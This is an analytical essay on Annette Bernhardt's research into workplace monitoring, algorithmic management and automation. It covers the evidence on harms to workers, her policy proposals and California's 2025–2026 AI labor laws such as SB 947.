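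Jessie Hammerling of the Labor Center brought the five studies together in a 2022 report. BenefitsPRO's *New technologies threaten hospital jobs and working conditions* (2022) reports that she concluded new technology would probably have limited effects on the overall number of jobs. She was more worried about wages, deskilling, privacy and autonomy. Bernhardt, who helped guide the research, makes a similar argument.

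The forecasts about job numbers have become outdated faster than the findings about monitoring. Like Frey and Osborne, some of the researchers underestimated chatbots. Carré and colleagues thought shoppers would go to stores for more personal advice than a chatbot could give, and Litwin expected empathy and communication to remain human strengths. Employers' reasons for timing workers' scans have not changed as chatbots have.

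### How common are these harms?

Case studies and workers' testimony show that employers use technology in these ways, but not how often. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng (2023), in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, acknowledged "a dearth of comprehensive, reliable data" on the question. A large Census Bureau survey found that 6.6% of firms used some AI-related technology in 2018, but the bureau did not ask directly about systems for monitoring or managing workers. Winton (2025), in *Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets*, described academic research on technology in ordinary stores as limited and named the study by Carré and colleagues as a notable exception.

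Bernhardt and colleagues took their most direct figures from Kristen Harknett and Daniel Schneider, who surveyed 10,000 retail and food service workers at 140 US employers in the fall of 2022. Eighty percent said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. Nearly a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that the employer was also monitoring them outside work.

These results suggest that electronic monitoring was already normal in large retail and restaurant companies. They don't show that 80% of workers suffered harm, since monitoring ranges from a register that records mistakes to a camera that scores every movement. Many of the workers who believed they were monitored outside work may also have been wrong, although people can feel watched even when nobody is watching. Harknett and Schneider recruited workers through Facebook advertisements, so those with complaints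 may have been more willing to answer. The survey is now four years old.

The evidence on stress is better because it comes from many studies rather than a few workers' accounts. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 studies of electronic performance monitoring. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, Ravid's team found that monitoring increased stress whatever the features of the system, with "little evidence" that it improved performance.

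The second finding complicates Bernhardt's case, though. If monitoring generally makes people work faster, researchers should usually see at least some measures of performance improve. Speed may rise while quality falls, or monitoring may do little to intensify work unless employers add quotas and threats of dismissal, as in some warehouses. In either case, evidence that monitoring is common doesn't show that speed-up is equally common.

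Monitoring can also backfire on employers. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island formed a union in 2022, partly because they were frustrated by constant automated tracking, according to Boston Review's *Workplace Data Is a Tool of Class Warfare*.

### When the same tool can help

Bernhardt and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that the harms "are not inevitable" and that technology can make workers safer and their jobs less monotonous. Their report describes hotel housekeepers who carry panic buttons to summon help if a guest attacks them. It also describes a system on some construction sites that predicts when a worker is about to walk into the path of heavy machinery, makes a wristband vibrate and switches the machine off. Gutelius and Theodore reported that when the wholesaler Boxed automated its warehouses, it retrained its staff instead of laying them off. The reports don't measure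 how many injuries the devices prevented or how many companies acted as Boxed did.

A small difference in how an employer sets up a tool often determines whether it helps or harms workers. One kind of panic button sends a signal only when a housekeeper presses it, while another tracks her location all day, and a manager can use that record to judge her work. Scheduling software can account for workers' preferences and avoid giving someone a late shift followed by an early one, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that managers and programmers often don't fully turn these functions on.

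Litwin applied the same reasoning to health care. A hospital that buys robots to deliver meals can employ fewer dietary clerks, or it can train the clerks to advise patients about food. A home care agency can use smartphones to check on its aides, or it can use them to connect aides with patients' doctors and nurses and pay the aides more for the added responsibility. The better uses were mostly proposals, so they don't show what employers usually choose.

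The stress research limits this argument. If monitoring raises stress regardless of a system's features, a more considerate design may reduce some harms, such as unfair dismissals, but not the stress of being watched. For that stress, the important decision may be whether to monitor workers at all.

Some states monitor home care workers much more closely than others do, even though they are all following the same federal law. In 2016 Congress required states to verify visits by home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Every state has to record the same basic facts, including who provided the care, where and for how long. California asks workers to enter this information in an online portal. Other states make workers install an app that tracks their location in real time, and states may add facial recognition or fingerprints.

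## Who decides what technology does to work, and what would Bernhardt change?

State officials decided how closely to monitor home care workers, and Bernhardt thinks people make similar choices about most technology at work. In her view, technology's effects on jobs depend on employers' strategies, workers' bargaining power and the law. She found evidence for this in banks long before she wrote about robots.

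### Tellers at two banks

Cash machines do part of a bank teller's job, which made banks a good place to study automation. Bernhardt followed her 1998 case study of banking with *It's Not Just the ATMs* (Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2001), which compared two American banks using interviews conducted there from 1997 to 1999. Restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated staff. The two banks followed different strategies for lower-skill jobs, with different effects, particularly on tellers. Hunter and colleagues concluded that new technology gives managers an opportunity to reform a workplace but doesn't determine what happens to jobs and pay.

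Both banks operated in the same country in the same years, so general progress in banking technology can't easily explain why their tellers fared differently. But the gains for college-educated staff suggest that technology and restructuring also favored some workers over others. Hunter and colleagues offered their account to complement theories that explain inequality by skills and technology. A study of two banks also can't show how often managers choose the better strategy for tellers.

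Larry Hunter, the lead author, described what influences that choice in an interview with Wharton Magazine at about the same time, drawing on related research on call centers, which were taking over routine inquiries from bank branches. At one bank, call center staff could progress from simple transactions to dealing with business clients. But managers could also use technology to make the jobs "boring and dead-end", which lowered labor costs. Hunter thought managers were relatively free to do this because banks had no unions. Pay mattered too, since an employer who has to pay $13 an hour will look for a way to get $13 worth of work. In Tampa and San Antonio, competition for staff had pushed starting wages up to $11 or $12, and employers who had planned on cheap labor didn't know how to make these workers productive enough.

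Managers therefore choose how to use technology, but wages and unions affect which choice is profitable. Brishen Rogers, whose essay on basic income Bernhardt answered in 2017, made a similar point about law in a reply in Boston Review that year. Rogers argued that part-time work and self-employment are partly firms' responses to legal rules, and that legislatures and courts had encouraged outsourcing by limiting employers' duties and unions' power to strike. Rogers also cited another contributor's observation that Uber drivers do much better in some legal environments than in others.

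### Mitigation, bargaining and governance

In her 2017 Boston Review essay, Bernhardt ordered her proposals from the least to the most interventionist. She began with mitigation, which means helping workers harmed by a new technology. She proposed funds for particular industries or occupations, and a counterpart to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Business taxes could pay for this, such as a tax on robots, which Bill Gates had endorsed, or a charge on Uber for every self-driving car it put on the road.

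Bernhardt also suggested a tax on deskilling, and laws that would make employers keep and retrain staff when a technology changed the skills their jobs required. The deskilling tax would be hard to run, because officials would have to judge whether a new scanner or program had reduced the skill a job required. She didn't explain how they would judge this.

She counted basic income as a form of mitigation too, and wanted to add to it rather than replace it.

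Her second strategy was collective bargaining, through which a union can influence how an employer introduces a machine. In the 1960s and 1970s the West Coast longshore union bargained over shipping containers, which let cranes move cargo that dockworkers had handled piece by piece. Employers still got the containers, but the union secured a share of the benefit for dockworkers through guaranteed pensions, incentives for early retirement and job security for the workers already on the docks.

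Job security for existing workers does little to help young people looking for a first job, who have fared worst in occupations exposed to AI.

Bernhardt wanted unions to bargain over small changes as well, so that management consultants weren't the only people advising employers on them. She also proposed that app companies that match workers with jobs should get a business license only if they stay neutral when workers try to organize and let them communicate securely with one another.

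Bernhardt's most ambitious strategy, governance, would give workers and the public a say in which technologies are developed and for what purposes. Legislators can do some of this by regulating products. Bernhardt asked how different ride-sharing would look if they had classified Uber as a taxi company. She also wanted the law to create oversight bodies in which several groups would decide together what to develop. She saw the public money that pays for much research, often at universities, as a source of leverage.

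Bernhardt thought health care might be a good place to start, because the public interest is clear and new systems for patient records and diagnosis had already run into competing goals. But she didn't say who would choose the members of an oversight body, or what would happen if nurses wanted one design and patients another.

### From principles to bills

Bernhardt and colleagues turned part of this program into detailed principles in their 2021 report. They argued that a low-wage worker who can't easily find a better job isn't in a position to refuse monitoring, so the law should limit what employers may do even when workers have agreed to it. Employers could collect only the data workers' jobs required, and could never sell it. They could monitor workers electronically only for core business tasks, safety or legal compliance. Health and safety agencies would review productivity monitoring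 to make sure it didn't push people to work at dangerous speeds. Before adopting an algorithm, an employer would have to assess the harm it might do. Unions would have the right to bargain over all these technologies.

Most of the principles concern how employers use technology that already exists, so they are more modest than the governance Bernhardt wanted in 2017 but much easier to write into a bill.

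By November 2025, the Labor Center's policy guide covered more than 350 bills and laws, according to Khan and Bernhardt. The broadest bills regulated both monitoring and algorithmic management in every industry, and none of them became law that year. California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and from using them to punish workers for unionizing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

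The legislature passed SB 7 in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13. According to HR Dive, he said he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected that businesses would have to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools". CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and called for a more targeted approach.

Narrower laws did better. Besides the Illinois bans on replacing some workers with AI, Khan and Bernhardt list a Nevada law that protects mental health counselors in schools. Long Beach, California, limited the number of self-checkout counters in stores.

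Legislators also introduced scores of bills requiring a person to review software's recommendations. Dozens of states considered versions of a 2024 California law that lets only a licensed physician make the final decision to deny health insurance benefits. Khan and Bernhardt point out that some of these rules require only a simple review, while others let workers override the software without fear of discipline. A reviewer with hundreds of cases to check and no real authority will probably approve most of what the software recommends.

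### What California enacted in 2026

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947 (a successor to SB 7) and several other bills on AI at work. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had pressed him to sign nine bills that year and got seven. Two weeks before the signing, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

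The new laws resemble the 2021 principles but are weaker. The table compares them, using the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) and the summaries of two surveillance laws in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

| Subject | Proposed in 2021 | Enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline and dismissal | Employers may not rely "exclusively or even mainly" on an algorithm | Employers may not rely solely on one; if they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision |
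| Hiring and promotion | The same limit | No such limit in SB 947 |
| Workers' data | A right to see, correct and download it | A right to a description of the data, if software was the main basis for discipline or dismissal |
| Emotions | No algorithms that judge emotion, personality or health | Limits on AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data |
| Private spaces | No monitoring in restrooms, in break rooms or off duty | A general ban on surveillance in workplace bathrooms |

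SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that led the software to recommend it. Suppose that a pallet blocks a warehouse aisle, a worker's scanner records a long gap, and the software recommends dismissal. The reviewer could ask the supervisor what happened, but could also use the same record of scans as corroboration. The worker has some protection, because an employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds misleading. In a legal dispute, the employer must also show that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the software.

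The penalty is $500 per violation, and the state can also seek an injunction and punitive damages. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their data from the previous 12 months, but legislators removed both rights, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

These cuts, and the omission of hiring and promotion, may have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign. Johnson reports that labor leaders had also told Newsom his decisions on the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. The unions' success fits Bernhardt's view that the rules for technology depend partly on who has power.

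Newsom also signed SB 951, which requires companies to disclose in mass layoff notices when AI is wholly or substantially the cause. This could improve on counts that rely on voluntary disclosure, although layoff notices won't show which firms have stopped hiring. The law also requires a state agency to study how AI affects hiring, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Other laws from that September prohibit the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human.

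Newsom accepted limits on how employers use AI, but one of the bills he vetoed was closer to Bernhardt's idea of governance. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that the bill would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members.

Bernhardt, whom Merchant still identified as director of the Berkeley program, called the new laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" and said there was much more to do. SB 947 doesn't take effect until July 1, 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether it reduces unfair dismissals.

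### Competition, relocation and delay

An employer that wants to keep its staff can still lose business to a rival that automates. American labor law makes this worse, according to American Compass. Unions can usually bargain with only one company at a time, so a unionized company hesitates to make commitments about technology that its competitors don't have to match. The longshore union had an advantage because it negotiated with an association of employers for the whole West Coast, and shipping lines couldn't easily avoid every port there.

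Bernhardt and her co-authors' answer in 2021 was that the law should set the same standards for all employers, including their subcontractors and technology vendors. If every warehouse in a state has to follow the same rule, none can undercut the others by ignoring it. This is a good answer for work that has to stay near its customers, such as nursing and grocery delivery.

The argument is weaker for work that can move. Hunter saw companies place call centers where labor was cheap, and an employer could avoid a state's rules the same way. California now requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, but a company could presumably use staff in another state. Khan and Bernhardt don't answer this objection. They defend state laws by arguing that the federal government has failed to act and that states have long led on labor standards.

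State laws may not survive in any case. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* describes a 2025 federal executive action directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Protection can also delay useful technology. Khan and Bernhardt mention a Texas bill that would prohibit using AI to replace or supplement teachers in classrooms, which would block augmentation, the use of technology that Bernhardt prefers. A ban on AI counselors may protect patients from bad advice, but it could leave some people who can't find or afford a human counselor without help. The cost-benefit analysis that Bernhardt proposed for self-driving trucks would have to count such losses as well as the harm to workers.

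Bernhardt argues that giving workers a say doesn't have to hold back innovation, because they know how their jobs are done. Khan and Bernhardt add that employers sometimes automate even when it doesn't raise productivity. Both points support consulting workers about a new system, but keeping out a system that works well would need a separate reason, such as the value of having a human teacher.

Rogers described a different compromise in Denmark, where employers can dismiss workers freely and unions typically set high minimum standards without bargaining over how firms organize work. This approach slows new technology less than a ban on replacing an occupation, but gives workers less control over how their jobs change.

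There is more evidence on what contracts and laws contain than on whether they change how employers use technology. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) recommends *Negotiating Tech*, the Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of provisions in American union contracts. The inventory shows that unions have won terms on technology. To learn whether these terms change what employers do, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without them. The longshore agreement and the different state rules for home care workers show that bargaining and law can matter, but both are favorable cases because the work was hard to relocate.

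### If AI becomes cheaper than workers

All these measures would be less likely to work if AI could do most tasks at a lower cost than people. A tax on replacing workers is the clearest example. Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year and AI can do the same job for $50,000. A tax of a little over $10,000 a year would remove the saving. If the price of the AI fell to $5,000, the tax would have to exceed $55,000, which is eleven times the price of the AI.

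Subsidies have the same limit. California's new Community NEWS Act gives local news publishers a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, which campaigned for the law, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation". In the example above, the credit would reduce the worker's cost to $40,000, which would save the job if AI cost $50,000 but not if it cost $5,000.

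A smaller tax could still be useful because it would raise money even if it didn't save jobs. An employer who saved $55,000 by replacing a worker could pay $10,000 in tax and still keep $45,000. The government could spend the tax money on the income replacement that Bernhardt expected people to need. Retraining would help only if there were other jobs to train for.

Rules on monitoring and dismissal would protect fewer people if employment fell. SB 947 stops an employer from leaving a dismissal to software, but a human manager can still dismiss the worker and give the job to AI. Such rules might encourage replacement by making people more expensive to employ. Rogers argued in 2017 that we didn't have to choose between better labor standards and keeping jobs from robots. That was reasonable for jobs that machines couldn't do at any price, but it becomes less convincing as AI gets closer to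 replacing the worker.

Bans on replacing workers in an occupation with AI could keep them employed even if AI were almost free. But taxpayers and customers would pay the extra cost of employing people, which would grow as AI got cheaper. They might accept this for teachers and nurses because they want a person in those jobs, but they would have less reason to accept it for translators or court reporters, whom some of the 2025 bills would also protect.

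Collective bargaining would weaken most. The longshore union could stop ships from being unloaded, but a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with AI. Unions would do better to negotiate while employers still need their members. They could ask for job security and a share of future savings, since Khan and Bernhardt want workers to help decide how the gains from technology are divided.

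Workers would still have their votes. Unions influenced Newsom in 2026 through his hopes of becoming president, and that kind of pressure can work even if employers don't need anyone's labor. But it takes organization, and unions get most of their money and members from people who have jobs.
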